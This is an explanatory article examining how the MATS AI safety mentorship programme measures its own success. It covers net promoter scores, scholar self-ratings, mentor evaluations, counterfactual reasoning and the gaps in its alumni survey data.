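# Mentor ratings and scholar surveys as measures of success in MATS retrospectives

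## What MATS is and what its retrospectives measure

MATS (from Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a research mentorship programme for people entering AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Newcomers, whom MATS calls scholars or, more recently, fellows, work under an established researcher for ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. The non-profit MATS Research runs the programme, which began in late 2021 and by August 2026 had trained more than 527 researchers by its own count.

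MATS has published retrospectives, which are public reports on how a cohort went. They include dozens of survey results, most prominently how strongly scholars would recommend the programme, how much scholars think they improved, and how promising mentors think their scholars are. Whether these results can show that MATS does any good depends partly on how the programme works, because the people surveyed also have other roles in it.

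### The programme

MATS described its summer 2026 cohort of 120 scholars and 100 mentors as its largest to date. In 2026 it also added an autumn cohort, scheduled for 28 September to 4 December, to its usual summer and winter ones. The next cohort begins on 19 January 2027. Each scholar works on a research project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. A research manager on the MATS staff tracks progress and helps when the work gets stuck. Scholars traditionally hand in a research plan midway and give a talk at a closing symposium. They can then apply for an extension phase of six to twelve months. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of applicants to this phase.

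Scholars pay nothing to take part, and for the coming winter MATS offers them a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and, for technical work, a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. Philanthropy covers nearly all of this. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations for 2025 totaling about $20.9 million. About 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, a foundation closely tied to it. AI companies have contributed much smaller amounts in computing credits and subscriptions, including an OpenAI package that MATS valued at $120,000.

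MATS picks mentors first and leaves the choice of scholars largely to them. The main reason, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, is that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their own projects. For the winter 2024-25 cohort, MATS asked 12 advisors from research non-profits, AI companies, think-tanks and grantmakers to rate 87 prospective mentors, and as a rule of thumb accepted anyone who averaged at least 7 out of 10. MATS described this as a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors, mentors select scholars, and scholars often select their projects.

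Applicants now go through three stages. The first is a general application that includes a 20-minute reasoning test. In the second, MATS evaluates those who advance; on the empirical track, for instance, it tests research taste and technical implementation. In the third, the remaining applicants apply to particular streams, each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. The mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they want. A matching process then combines their rankings with the applicants' own.

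MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023-24, and the acceptance rate ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. MATS has written that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. The mentor who rates a scholar at the end of the program is usually the person who chose that scholar, sometimes from several dozen applicants. A high rating could therefore mean that the scholar learned a great deal, that the mentor chose well, or that the mentor wants to believe they chose well.

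### From a good summer to lower risk

MATS's theory of change, its account of the steps by which the programme is supposed to achieve its aims, starts from a shortage of people. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, argued in a 2024 talk that AI safety is "talent-constrained". He said that if the problem is as hard as the Apollo programme was, it might take around 90,000 scientists and engineers, and growth of 28% a year would not supply them in time. He called the model behind this estimate useful but did not fully agree with it. MATS therefore tries to increase the number of researchers, who may join existing organisations, found new ones or work independently. It also hopes to help the mentors, who gain research assistance and practice at supervising.

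Rocket and colleagues named three dimensions on which MATS selects and develops scholars. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist area of AI safety, with enough technical ability in machine learning, computer science or mathematics to do novel research there. Breadth is familiarity with the field's organisations and research agendas, knowledge of useful results from different subfields, and the ability to review a literature. Taste is good judgement about which research questions to investigate, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress, how to present findings, and when to abandon a line of work. It also includes weighing the risk that a safety project will speed up AI capabilities.

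If the theory is right, a scholar finds the programme in Berkeley worthwhile and engages with it, becomes a better researcher, takes up a career in AI safety, and produces useful research, which lowers the risk from AI. MATS publishes measures of different steps in this sequence.

| Step | Measure | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Recommendation score; rating of the mentor | Scholars |
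| Skill | Self-rating of depth, breadth and taste | Scholars |
| Skill | Mentor evaluation | The scholar's own mentor |
| Skill | Grade for the research plan | Mostly MATS alumni |
| Skill | Grade for the symposium talk | Crowdsourced evaluators |
| Career | Alumni survey | Former scholars, months or years later |
| Useful research | Counts of papers and citations | MATS |
| Lower risk | None | No one |

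Most of the measures cover early outcomes, because a programme can survey its scholars on the last day, whereas a career takes years to develop and nobody knows how to measure a reduction in catastrophic risk. Rocket, Gil and colleagues wrote in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that it was too early to evaluate career benefits for that cohort. In *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, Kidd listed the research plan, the symposium talk, mentor reports and scholar self-reports as the evaluation milestones for the summer 2024 cohort, all of which fell within the programme.

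Each step from satisfaction to reduced risk needs its own assumption. Scholars can enjoy a programme and learn little from it. Those who become good researchers may work on something else, and a career in AI safety can produce papers that nobody needs. So evidence about satisfaction bears on risk only as far as all these assumptions hold. The distinction between satisfaction and impact is easy to lose in practice. Kidd's fundraising appeal for MATS's 2026 programmes, for example, listed participants' average rating of the programme, 9.4 out of 10, among its "impact stats", beside the share of alumni working on AI safety.

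The graded research plan comes closest to a direct test of skill. In summer 2023 each scholar had to describe a threat from AI, explain how a project could reduce it, and give a concrete plan of work. Seven alumni and one member of staff marked the plans against a rubric. This is better than asking scholars how much they have learned, though the graders were not independent of the programme. A single plan from the middle of the programme also cannot show improvement without an earlier one to compare it with.

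In their evaluations, mentors rate a scholar's present ability and predict what the scholar could achieve, such as writing a first-author paper at a top conference or getting an offer from an AI company's safety team. These predictions don't show whether scholars later did these things. MATS decided who entered the 2023 extension phase mainly on mentors' endorsements, plan grades and whether scholars had won outside funding. Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that scholars may for this reason avoid telling mentors about their problems, so mentors may be rating scholars without knowing about those problems. MATS kept its coaching staff separate from evaluation so that scholars had someone else to turn to.

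### The net promoter score

The retrospectives ask scholars how likely they are to recommend MATS to a friend or colleague, on a scale up to 10. The winter 2023-24 retrospective gives the average answer and also a net promoter score, or NPS. To calculate it, one counts the respondents who answer 9 or 10 (the "promoters", *P*) and those who answer 6 or below (the "detractors", *D*), and divides the difference by the number of respondents *N*:

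$$\text{NPS} = 100 \times \frac{P - D}{N}$$

People who answer 7 or 8 count only toward *N*. The score runs from −100, if everyone is a detractor, to +100, if everyone is a promoter.

Suppose that in a cohort of 60 scholars, 44 answer 9 or 10, 14 answer 7 or 8, and 2 answer 6. The NPS is 100 × (44 − 2)/60, or +70. If ten of the 44 had answered 8 instead of 9, the NPS would drop to 100 × (34 − 2)/60, or about +53, while the mean answer would fall by only 10/60, or about 0.17 of a point. If instead the two scholars who answered 6 had answered 0, the mean would fall by 0.2 and the NPS would stay at +70.

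Small cohorts make this worse. If we treat the 60 scholars as a random sample of the kind of people MATS admits, an NPS of +70 with these answers has a standard error of about 7 points. If two separate cohorts of 60 scored +70 and +53, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors of the difference, which chance alone could plausibly produce. Anyone comparing cohorts should look at the whole distribution of answers, or at least at the mean as well as the NPS.

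The score comes from customer research. *The One Number You Need to Grow*, Fred Reichheld's 2003 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, traced the idea to Enterprise Rent-A-Car, whose managers had found a way to track customer loyalty without long surveys. The consulting firm Bain & Company argued that ordinary satisfaction scores did not correlate consistently with what customers did or with growth, and that the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors did better. The original claim was therefore that a higher NPS predicts faster revenue growth.

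Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *The Net Promoter Score (NPS) Fails to Predict Revenue Growth*. Five surveys of American adults between 2006 and 2015 gave them 53 observations of 30 companies. They regressed each company's revenue growth on its NPS, controlling for industry and year. On Reichheld's own definition of growth, which averages growth from two years before the survey through one year after it, the relation was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.18). For growth in the year after the survey, the closest test of actual prediction, the estimate was slightly negative (p = 0.60). Only one of six definitions of growth gave even a marginal result (p = 0.10). Changing the cutoffs for promoters and detractors did not make the score predict growth, and satisfaction and liking did no better than the NPS. The most promising question was how many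 times people had actually recommended the company, which at least marginally predicted growth on three of the six definitions.

With 53 observations, the study could easily have missed a weak relation, so it does not show that the NPS is worthless to companies. It does remove any presumption that the score has special predictive power. Even if the NPS did predict revenue growth, that would be of limited use to MATS. The nearest thing MATS has to revenue growth is probably growth in applicants, since people who recommend a programme send others to it. Reichheld's argument did not address whether customers became more skilled or went on to do valuable research. In a retrospective, the NPS is best read as a harsh way of summarising satisfaction.

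### What a counterfactual is

The effect of MATS on a scholar is $Y_1 - Y_0$, where $Y_1$ is how the scholar's career turns out after MATS and $Y_0$ is the counterfactual, how the same career would have turned out without it. Nobody ever observes both for one person, so researchers have to estimate $Y_0$ from something else, usually from similar people who did not take part.

A recommendation score does not measure $Y_0$. When scholars in the 2023-24 cohort were asked what they would have been doing that winter without MATS, one said a regular software development job and another said the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme that ran in Berkeley at the same time. Both could sincerely give MATS a 10, even though the programme may have changed the first career entirely and the second hardly at all. Surveying more scholars would not solve this, because everyone who answers has been through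 the programme. Rocket and colleagues made a similar point about stipends, warning that alumni could not show whether the pay was too low, since anyone who found it too low would never have joined.

At the start of the winter 2023-24 programme, MATS had scholars complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…" by choosing a category. The answers are useful, but they cover only one season, and a scholar who would have spent the winter on coursework might still have reached the same job a year later. MATS also asked scholars to imagine that the programme didn't exist, rather than that it had rejected them. These situations differ because some mentors would have taught elsewhere if MATS didn't exist; several told MATS that they would have mentored for another programme.

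In 2023 MATS answered the worry that it was drawing people into AI development by saying that most of its scholars would have ended up in AI or machine learning anyway. This is plausible, since many of them were already graduate students in technical subjects. But if it is right, MATS cannot claim credit for bringing those people into AI, and its effect has to come from steering them towards safety work or making them better at it.

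The comparison also applies to jobs. If a safety team that hires a former scholar would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the gain to the field is the difference between the two hires, plus whatever the other candidate does instead. The research that mentors give up to work with scholars must also be subtracted from the total. In winter 2023-24, 74% of the mentors who responded said that mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS.

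## The 2023 and 2024 retrospectives: ratings by scholars and mentors

Most of the survey results from MATS's summer 2023 cohort of 60 scholars and its winter 2023-24 cohort of 63 can't be compared to tell whether the programme improved. MATS surveyed both cohorts in much the same way, but between them it reworded several questions, began testing some applicants' programming, and took on mostly new mentors.

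| Average result | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars' likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9 (NPS +69) | 9.2 (NPS +74) |
| Scholars' rating of their mentor | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Self-rating: breadth | +1.75 over the programme | +1.93 over the programme |
| Self-rating: depth | 7.2 for improvement | +1.53 over the programme |
| Self-rating: taste | 6.9 for improvement | +1.35 over the programme |
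| Self-rating: theory of change | 5.9 for improvement | +1.25 over the programme |
| Mentor evaluation: depth | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Mentor evaluation: breadth | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Mentor evaluation: taste | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Mentor evaluation: theory of change | – | 7.0 |
| Mentor's support for continued research | 8.1 | 8.1 |

### Recommendation scores

Scholars in both cohorts were keen to recommend MATS. Rocket and colleagues reported that nobody in the summer cohort gave a rating below 6. In the winter cohort, the mean rating was 0.3 higher and the NPS rose by 5 points to +74, which MATS took as evidence of a very successful programme.

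The rise is well within the range of chance. If *p* is the share of promoters, *d* the share of detractors and *n* the number of respondents, the 95% margin of error on an NPS is roughly

$$1.96 \times 100 \times \sqrt{\frac{p + d - (p - d)^2}{n}}$$

In winter, 56 scholars completed the final survey. Assuming one or two were detractors, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The summer retrospective doesn't include the number of respondents, but if it was similar, the margin on the difference between the two cohorts is about 18 points, more than three times the observed rise. Even a real rise would be hard to explain, because MATS had also cut the stipend, moved to a new campus and replaced its coaching service.

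Most scholars clearly liked the programme, though. Seven of the 63 winter scholars did not fill out the final survey. If all seven had been detractors, the NPS would still have been about +55.

Mentors were less enthusiastic. In winter, their mean likelihood of recommending MATS was 8.2, with an NPS of +37. One mentor answered 2, and MATS suspected that circumstances unrelated to the programme had lowered this score. With about 20 mentors, a single changed answer can move the NPS by 5 points or more.

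Researchers have long asked whether university students learn more from teaching they rate highly. The best evidence comes from large courses in which different instructors teach separate sections and every student sits the same exam. Researchers can check whether the sections with the best-rated instructors also get the best marks. An influential 1981 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen put the correlation at 0.43. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez (2017) re-analysed this literature in *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* and found that the high correlations came from small studies, while large studies showed little or no relation. Their updated meta-analysis found no significant correlation between ratings and learning.

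A research apprenticeship differs greatly from a lecture course with a common exam, and scholars who work with a mentor every week may judge teaching better than first-year students can. Still, given the finding, anyone who wants to treat a rating of 9.2 as evidence of learning would need to show that such ratings track learning.

### How scholars rated their own progress

For the retrospectives, MATS also asked scholars directly about their skills. It had not asked about technical depth at the start of the summer program, so at the end it asked scholars how much they had strengthened their technical skills compared with the summer they would otherwise have had. The average rating was 7.2 on a scale from 1 (no improvement) to 10 (significant improvement). MATS asked similar questions about how well scholars could steer their own research (taste) and explain how it would reduce risk (theory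 of change).

In winter, MATS asked scholars to rate their level at the start and again at the end, and Rocket and colleagues reported the average change. The average gain of 1.53 points in depth is a difference between two ratings, so it can't be compared with the summer score of 7.2, which is a direct rating of improvement. MATS also asked scholars to imagine their counterfactual only in the summer question.

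Breadth is the exception, because MATS asked both cohorts about it before and after the programme, but their starting points differed. Summer scholars gave their first rating just after Alignment 201, a course meant to give them a broad view of the field, although about a quarter of them had attended none of its discussion groups. Winter scholars mostly had no such course beforehand and took part in strategy discussions during the programme. Their gain of 1.93 would include some of what they learned in those discussions, while the summer scholars' gain of 1.75 excludes anything they learned from Alignment 201.

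Two summer scholars rated their breadth one point lower at the end than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggested that the scholars might have rated themselves inconsistently, since they could not see their earlier answers, or might have realised that their earlier understanding was less complete than they had thought. The winter retrospective gave the same two explanations. In the comments, a former scholar named Aaron suggested that these scholars might really have known less about the field's agendas by the end. MATS had led Aaron to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely. MATS agreed that forgetting was a good candidate explanation, given how quickly scholars had gone through Alignment 201.

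Psychologists call MATS's second explanation response-shift bias. George Howard and colleagues described it in 1979, after before-and-after self-ratings gave a misleading picture of change in five studies of training and other interventions. Someone who learns what good work looks like may start rating themselves more harshly. Suppose a scholar arrives and rates their own research taste 6, when an expert would rate it 4. Ten weeks later, the expert would rate it 6, and the scholar, who now applies the expert's standards, rates it 6 again. The survey shows no change, although the scholar has improved by two points. If this was common at MATS, the winter figures understate what scholars learned.

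Howard and colleagues' remedy was to ask people at the end of a course to rate both their present level and their level at the start, so that they apply one standard to both. But people can misremember where they started and so overestimate how much they improved. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills programme or a waiting list. Those who took the programme later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and so believed they had improved, although their grades were no better than those of the students on the waiting list.

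The second bias could affect the summer questions about improvement, and the first could affect the winter questions. If MATS asked the same scholars both kinds of question, it could at least see how much the answers differ. To find out which answers were more accurate, MATS would need to test scholars' skills at the start and end of the program.

### How mentors rated scholars

Mentor ratings avoid some of these problems, since mentors already know what good research looks like. But winter mentors rated their scholars only once, halfway through the programme. Their average ratings of 7.4 for depth, 6.9 for breadth, 7.2 for taste and 7.0 for theory of change therefore measure scholars' ability at that point, but not how much of it came from MATS. The four scores also aren't independent, because a mentor's overall impression of a scholar can affect all of them (the halo effect).

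MATS compared the mentors' scores with the scholars' own. It had no self-ratings from the middle of the programme, so it averaged each scholar's first and last ones. Mentors tended to rate scholars higher than scholars rated themselves, and the two groups assessed depth and breadth differently.

In summer, a 5 for depth meant "average for a researcher in this domain" and a 10 meant world class. The average scholar got a 7.0, which, taken literally, means that a cohort of newcomers was well above the average researcher in technical skill. This is possible because MATS is highly selective, but mentors may also have paid little attention to the definitions. Rocket and colleagues warned that each mentor had their own standards and that some had not answered the survey. The number of scholars per mentor also varied a lot. In winter, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind,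 had ten. If he rated all ten and was one point harsher than his colleagues, that alone would have lowered the cohort's average by almost 0.2, about half the difference in depth between the two cohorts.

Winter mentors also made forecasts. They marked which career outcomes they thought a scholar was likely to be able to achieve within a year "if they wanted to". Of the 56 scholars evaluated:

- 43 could write a first-author paper at a top conference.
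- 23 could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team.
- 9 could found a new AI safety research organisation.

These forecasts are more useful than a score out of 10 because they refer to events that anyone can recognise, but they are still hard to check. A scholar who never applies to a lab doesn't prove the mentor wrong, and "likely" could mean 55% or 95%. If it meant better than even odds, and the mentors were well calibrated, at least about 22 of the 43 should have produced the paper, provided that all of them tried. Asking for a percentage and recording who tried would have made the forecasts properly testable. Even then, a mentor could correctly forecast where a scholar would end up when MATS had not helped that scholar at all.

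Finally, mentors' average rating of their support for further work was 8.1 in both cohorts, but MATS asked each cohort's mentors a different question. In summer it asked how strongly the mentor supported the scholar's *research* continuing. A 10 meant that the mentor would be very disappointed if it stopped, a 5 meant being on the fence, and a 1 meant being fine with its stopping. In winter it asked whether the *scholar* should receive further support from MATS or grantmakers, and a 10 meant that the mentor believed this very strongly. A mentor might well want a talented scholar to receive funding even if their current project is no longer worth continuing.

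Mentors' endorsements counted towards extension places, so a mentor who wanted to keep a good collaborator had a reason to rate them highly. MATS accepted 25 of 33 applicants to the extension in summer and 36 of 50 in winter, with a few winter applications still pending.

Funding decisions by outside grantmakers offer a partial check on the ratings. In winter, 42 scholars applied for extension funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work, and 30 received it. These awards are stronger evidence than another survey average because the fund was allocating its own money. They are not fully independent of MATS, however, because it had designed the research-plan assignment around the fund's application form. One of the fund's grantmakers had also run a workshop for scholars, and the fund may have heard mentors' views.

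MATS's presentation of the support ratings drew criticism on the forum LessWrong, where Rocket, Gil and colleagues had posted the summer retrospective. The retrospective's opening summary said that mentors had rated their enthusiasm at 7 or higher for 94% of scholars. A commenter, Vaniver, asked for the share at 9 or higher, because people often treat a 7 or an 8 as neutral. On that reading, the figure meant that 6% of scholars had failed, but not that the other 94% had succeeded. MATS replied that 46% of scholars had received a 9 or higher (28% a 9 and 18% a 10).

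In the same thread, a reader thought the 46% was pretty good but complained that the summary seemed to be "trying to oversell me on something". They suggested giving the average for each question instead. One MATS mentor wrote that they had given "a bunch of 7s and 8s" to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was very obviously justified. The reader said that this changed their mind a bit.

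The 94% threshold was flattering, but the mentor's comment shows that the NPS convention of giving no credit for a 7 or 8 can be too harsh for ratings like these. The best fix is to publish the whole distribution. MATS had tried to, but its graph cut off the scores of 10. MATS corrected the graph after the critic couldn't match it to the percentages. It also added the mentors' ratings of depth, breadth, taste and motivation, which it had left out of the original post to save space.

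### Motivation and the AI companies

A more pointed dispute followed the winter retrospective. Before a career fair, 23 scholars were asked which organisations they most wanted to see there, and their top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, doubted that these were more useful places for most scholars than government AI safety institutes, independent evaluators or new organisations. MATS accepted that money and status might partly motivate some scholars, but said that most cared a great deal about reducing risk. It cited mentors' ratings of scholars' "value alignment", meaning how strongly a wish for good outcomes from AI drives them. The median scholar scored 8 out of 10, and about 85% scored 6 or higher. A 5 described someone partly motivated by this who might switch focus if it became too inconvenient.

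Another commenter objected that many of these mentors worked at or closely with the same companies. If the worry is that prestige draws people to AI companies, people who took that path themselves are poorly placed to judge.

MATS replied that mentors at the companies gave their scholars an average of 7.3 for value alignment, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. They rated 78% of their scholars at 6 or higher, while other mentors did so for 90%. Among scholars who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at one of the companies, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. MATS concluded that these mentors were more discerning or had more scholars with weak motivation, and probably both. The commenter thought weak motivation was a much more likely explanation than discerning mentors.

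The breakdown counts against the simplest version of the objection, since company mentors did not give higher marks. They might still have been lenient, if their scholars deserved even lower marks. Each scholar had a score only from their own mentor, so the data can't show whether low marks reflect strict marking or weak motivation. MATS could have tested this by having mentors from both groups rate some of the same scholars. Even that would not fully address the commenter's concern that working for a company makes it harder to see whether joining one does any good.

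### Averages and outstanding scholars

The broadest objection was to the choice of measures. A commenter on the summer retrospective wrote that a potential donor would care much more about whether the research was good and whether the programme produced people who went on to matter than about an average from an end-of-year survey. The commenter asked MATS to name its most valuable research outputs and the scholars it was most excited about, and guessed that the top one to three outputs and the top one to five scholars accounted for most of the impact.

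Both retrospectives justify MATS's demanding admissions process on the grounds that most of the program's expected impact comes from the most promising people. If that is right, averages are a poor summary of success. In a cohort of 60 with a mean rating of 8.1, a scholar who became the most important researcher of the decade could raise the mean by at most about 0.03, because the scale stops at 10.

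MATS replied that it needed perhaps three to twelve months to judge a cohort's careers and was preparing a separate report based on alumni surveys. It also expected scholars' later careers to have more impact than the work they produced in Berkeley. Some mentors put less emphasis on output so that scholars could change direction often and develop better taste.

The commenter agreed that careers mattered more but thought that early research was a decent sign of how they would go. It could mislead, for example when a mentor hands over a ready-made project and the scholar never has to come up with an idea. But high-quality, original work during the programme would be a strong signal, and a whole cohort without any would be a reason to rethink the programme. This seems right, and MATS could have reported on research quality without waiting a year. It could have asked outside researchers to assess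 the best few projects, which would have avoided the awkwardness of ranking scholars in public.

### What the surveys changed

The surveys were much more useful for running the programme. Scholars know whether a seminar was worth an hour of their time, and MATS can act on their answers without knowing how their careers would have gone had they not joined MATS.

MATS held 23 seminars in the summer, but attendance was low, so it planned 12 to 16 for the winter and held 12. Alignment 201 got an average rating of 6.8 and an NPS of −18, and MATS replaced it with seven weekly strategy discussions. These also got mixed reviews. The median scholar went to four of the seven, and more than half would have preferred fewer, so MATS decided to make them opt-in. After alumni said they would have come for less money, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which it estimated paid for about 18 extra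 scholars.

The change in staff support shows how little a headline score can contribute to such decisions. MATS came to think that the strict confidentiality of its summer coaching service, Scholar Support, was wasteful, because mentors would benefit from knowing how their scholars were doing. After a trial with one mentor's scholars, it switched mainly to research managers, who report to the mentor. Scholars' average likelihood of recommending the service was 7.9 before and after the change, and the NPS fell from +28 to +23.

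MATS also asked scholars how large a grant they would have accepted in place of the support. The average fell from $3,705 to $1,711, while the median rose from $750 to $1,000. One summer scholar had answered $40,000, which alone added at least $800 to the average because no more than 49 people had used the service. More specific questions were more useful in practice. After 40% of the mentors with a research manager said their manager could use more research experience, MATS made prior research experience a key factor in its next round of hiring.

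## Alumni surveys of 2024 and 2025: what would have happened without MATS

MATS mostly left careers out of its retrospectives because it needed more time to judge them, so it surveyed alumni later. Most respondents were working on AI safety, and many credited MATS with some of what they had achieved. But a large share of alumni did not respond, and the surveys did not include applicants MATS had rejected.

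### What scholars would have done instead

MATS had already asked scholars during the programme what they might have done instead. In the summer 2023 retrospective (first posted as *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*), 50% of scholars said they might have spent the summer on independent research, 46% on building skills by themselves and 41% at a tech company, with more than one choice allowed. Thirteen scholars, ten of them students, would probably have done research under a mentor anyway.

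The following winter, Rocket and colleagues found that 24% of scholars expected they would have done alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, without a mentor, and another 13% with one. So up to 37% of the cohort expected to work on alignment that winter even without MATS. A further 21% would have worked at a tech company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. One scholar expected to be "doing similar research but more independently and with less mentorship". For someone like that, the effect of MATS depends on how much the mentorship and setting improved the work.

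MATS asked about this difference in an optional survey in summer 2023. Of the 60 scholars in the cohort, 17 responded, and all of them said they would have spent their time less usefully without MATS. Nine chose "somewhat less usefully" and eight "much less usefully", so about half seem to have had a decent alternative. Scholars who were disappointed with their summer may have been less inclined to respond, and those who did respond had to guess how they would otherwise have spent it.

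### Careers in the 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. It got 72 responses, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the 72, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are bad). Another 29% were researching alignment independently. MATS added the two groups and reported that 78% were working on alignment. The second group is harder to interpret, because "independent research" could describe both a well-funded researcher and someone who is between jobs and still writing.

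The bigger problem is the 85 or so alumni who did not respond. If *r* is the response rate and *p* is the share of respondents working on alignment, the share of all alumni doing so, *θ*, must satisfy

$$rp \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; rp + (1 - r)$$

The lower limit is the share if no non-respondents work on alignment, and the upper limit is the share if all of them do. Since 78% of the 72 respondents is 56 people, the true share lies between 56/157 (about 36%) and 141/157 (about 90%). Neither extreme is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the share would be about 57%.

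These limits are wide because they assume nothing about who responds. MATS could narrow them without another survey, since most people's employers are publicly known. In a comment on the analysis, MATS wrote that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data were incomplete.

MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful, and later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Of the five people originally counted, two had not completed the programme in the period covered and another two had responded too late to be in the dataset. MATS later commented that, in its longer-term career records, the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs was 8 to 1. In the survey it was 35 to 1, not counting independent researchers. Later cohorts may explain part of the gap. A gap would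 also be expected if alumni who had gone into capabilities work were reluctant to tell a safety programme about it.

### What alumni credited to MATS

In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common kind was a LessWrong post (45%), which can be serious research but doesn't have to pass peer review.

MATS also reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This can't be 78% of all respondents, because that would be 56 people and only 49 had published anything. If it means 78% of those who had published, it is about 38 people, or 53% of all respondents.

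The headline figure also combines the answers "possibly" and "probably", so it doesn't show how many people gave each. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication would not have happened without MATS, and "probably" means 75%. We should then expect MATS to have made the difference for about 10 of the 38 people if they all answered "possibly", and about 29 if they all answered "probably".

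Some answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. Alumni could select several effects for the same outcome, and one who had organised two conferences selected three: that the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS, that MATS sped them up by less than six months, and that it sped them up by more than six months. The surveys could have avoided this by asking for one best guess, such as the chance that the work would have appeared within a year anyway.

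Some alumni made much larger claims. One wrote that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A founder of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, thought something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but that MATS probably brought it forward by more than a year. If a few people account for most of the programme's impact, such cases matter more than the 78%. They are also easier to check, since one could ask each co-founder separately how they met and what they were planning before MATS, although the founders can only guess what would have happened without it.

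MATS also asked whether it had made any career outcome worse. Many alumni said no, but others described real costs:

- One would have spent more time learning to code, though they thought this roughly balanced out.
- One thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job.
- One said that leaving for MATS had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor.
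- One probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that this change was good.
- One called the experience slightly negative overall. It had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement.

The last two show that a counterfactual effect isn't always a benefit. MATS did not report how many alumni described harm, and people who left the field after a bad experience are probably the least likely to answer a survey like this.

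### Five months after the extension phase

After the winter 2023-24 MATS programme, 36 scholars continued their projects in an extension phase from April to July 2024. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and four were doing some safety-related work. Three (17%) had no paid position of any kind, which MATS considered a partial failure on its part to prepare scholars for life after the programme. It planned to offer more career coaching and help with backup plans.

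Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were doing PhDs. Fewer had jobs at established organisations, either one or about three according to MATS's own figures. One scholar had co-founded a research organisation, Decode Research.

Most scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI models. MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned this and succeeded. Several had tried, and at least one person who had aimed for one was now out of work. One person joined a frontier lab, but in a technical role outside safety.

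This fits poorly with the mentors' forecast that 23 of the 56 scholars they evaluated could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. If anything, scholars in the extension should have had better chances than the rest, because mentors' endorsements helped decide who got in. But anyone who went straight from the main programme to a lab didn't need an extension, and half of the extension scholars are missing from the follow-up. The forecast year was also not quite over.

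The number of scholars who applied also matters, but MATS did not report it. If each applicant had an even chance of an offer, all would be rejected one time in eight with three applicants, and one time in 64 with six. The follow-up is a reason to doubt the forecasts, but it is too small to refute them.

The same worst-case calculation can be applied to each of these results:

| Result | Respondents / group | Share reported | Possible range for the whole group |
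|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023: time less useful without MATS | 17 / 60 | 100% | 28–100% |
| 2024 alumni: working on alignment | 72 / about 157 | 78% | 36–90% |
| 2024 alumni: published alignment research | 72 / about 157 | 68% | 31–85% |
| Extension: full-time in AI safety | 18 / 36 | 61% | 31–81% |
| Extension: no paid position | 18 / 36 | 17% | 8–58% |

### The 2025 survey and the unsigned website

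MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The results appear in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a page on a website about how MATS selects scholars. The site's front page, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and introduces 31 analyses.

The site names no author or organisation. Whoever made it had access to application scores, mentor evaluations and survey responses, and recommended changes to the admissions process for autumn 2026, so the most likely source is MATS staff or someone working for them. The figures deserve less trust than those in a signed MATS report.

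Some of the figures can't be taken at face value. The site breaks down 106 of the respondents by cohort. Summed across cohorts, about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab. These categories could overlap, but an overlap that large isn't plausible, and the written summary on the same page gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+" across cohorts. A coding error seems the most likely explanation, and both columns are best ignored.

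The publication figures look more reasonable. Across the 106 respondents, about 64% had published something after MATS and about a third had a paper at a top conference. In the newest cohort, 33% to 40% had published, compared with 64% to 83% of the summer 2024 cohort. The newest cohort, which made up 33 of the 106 respondents, had its main programme in summer 2025, around the time of the survey. Many of its members had barely had time to publish, so their lower rate isn't evidence that MATS was getting worse.

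The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The site's summary puts professional connections and a stronger résumé ahead of skills, but its own table has a different order:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
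| Other | 6 |

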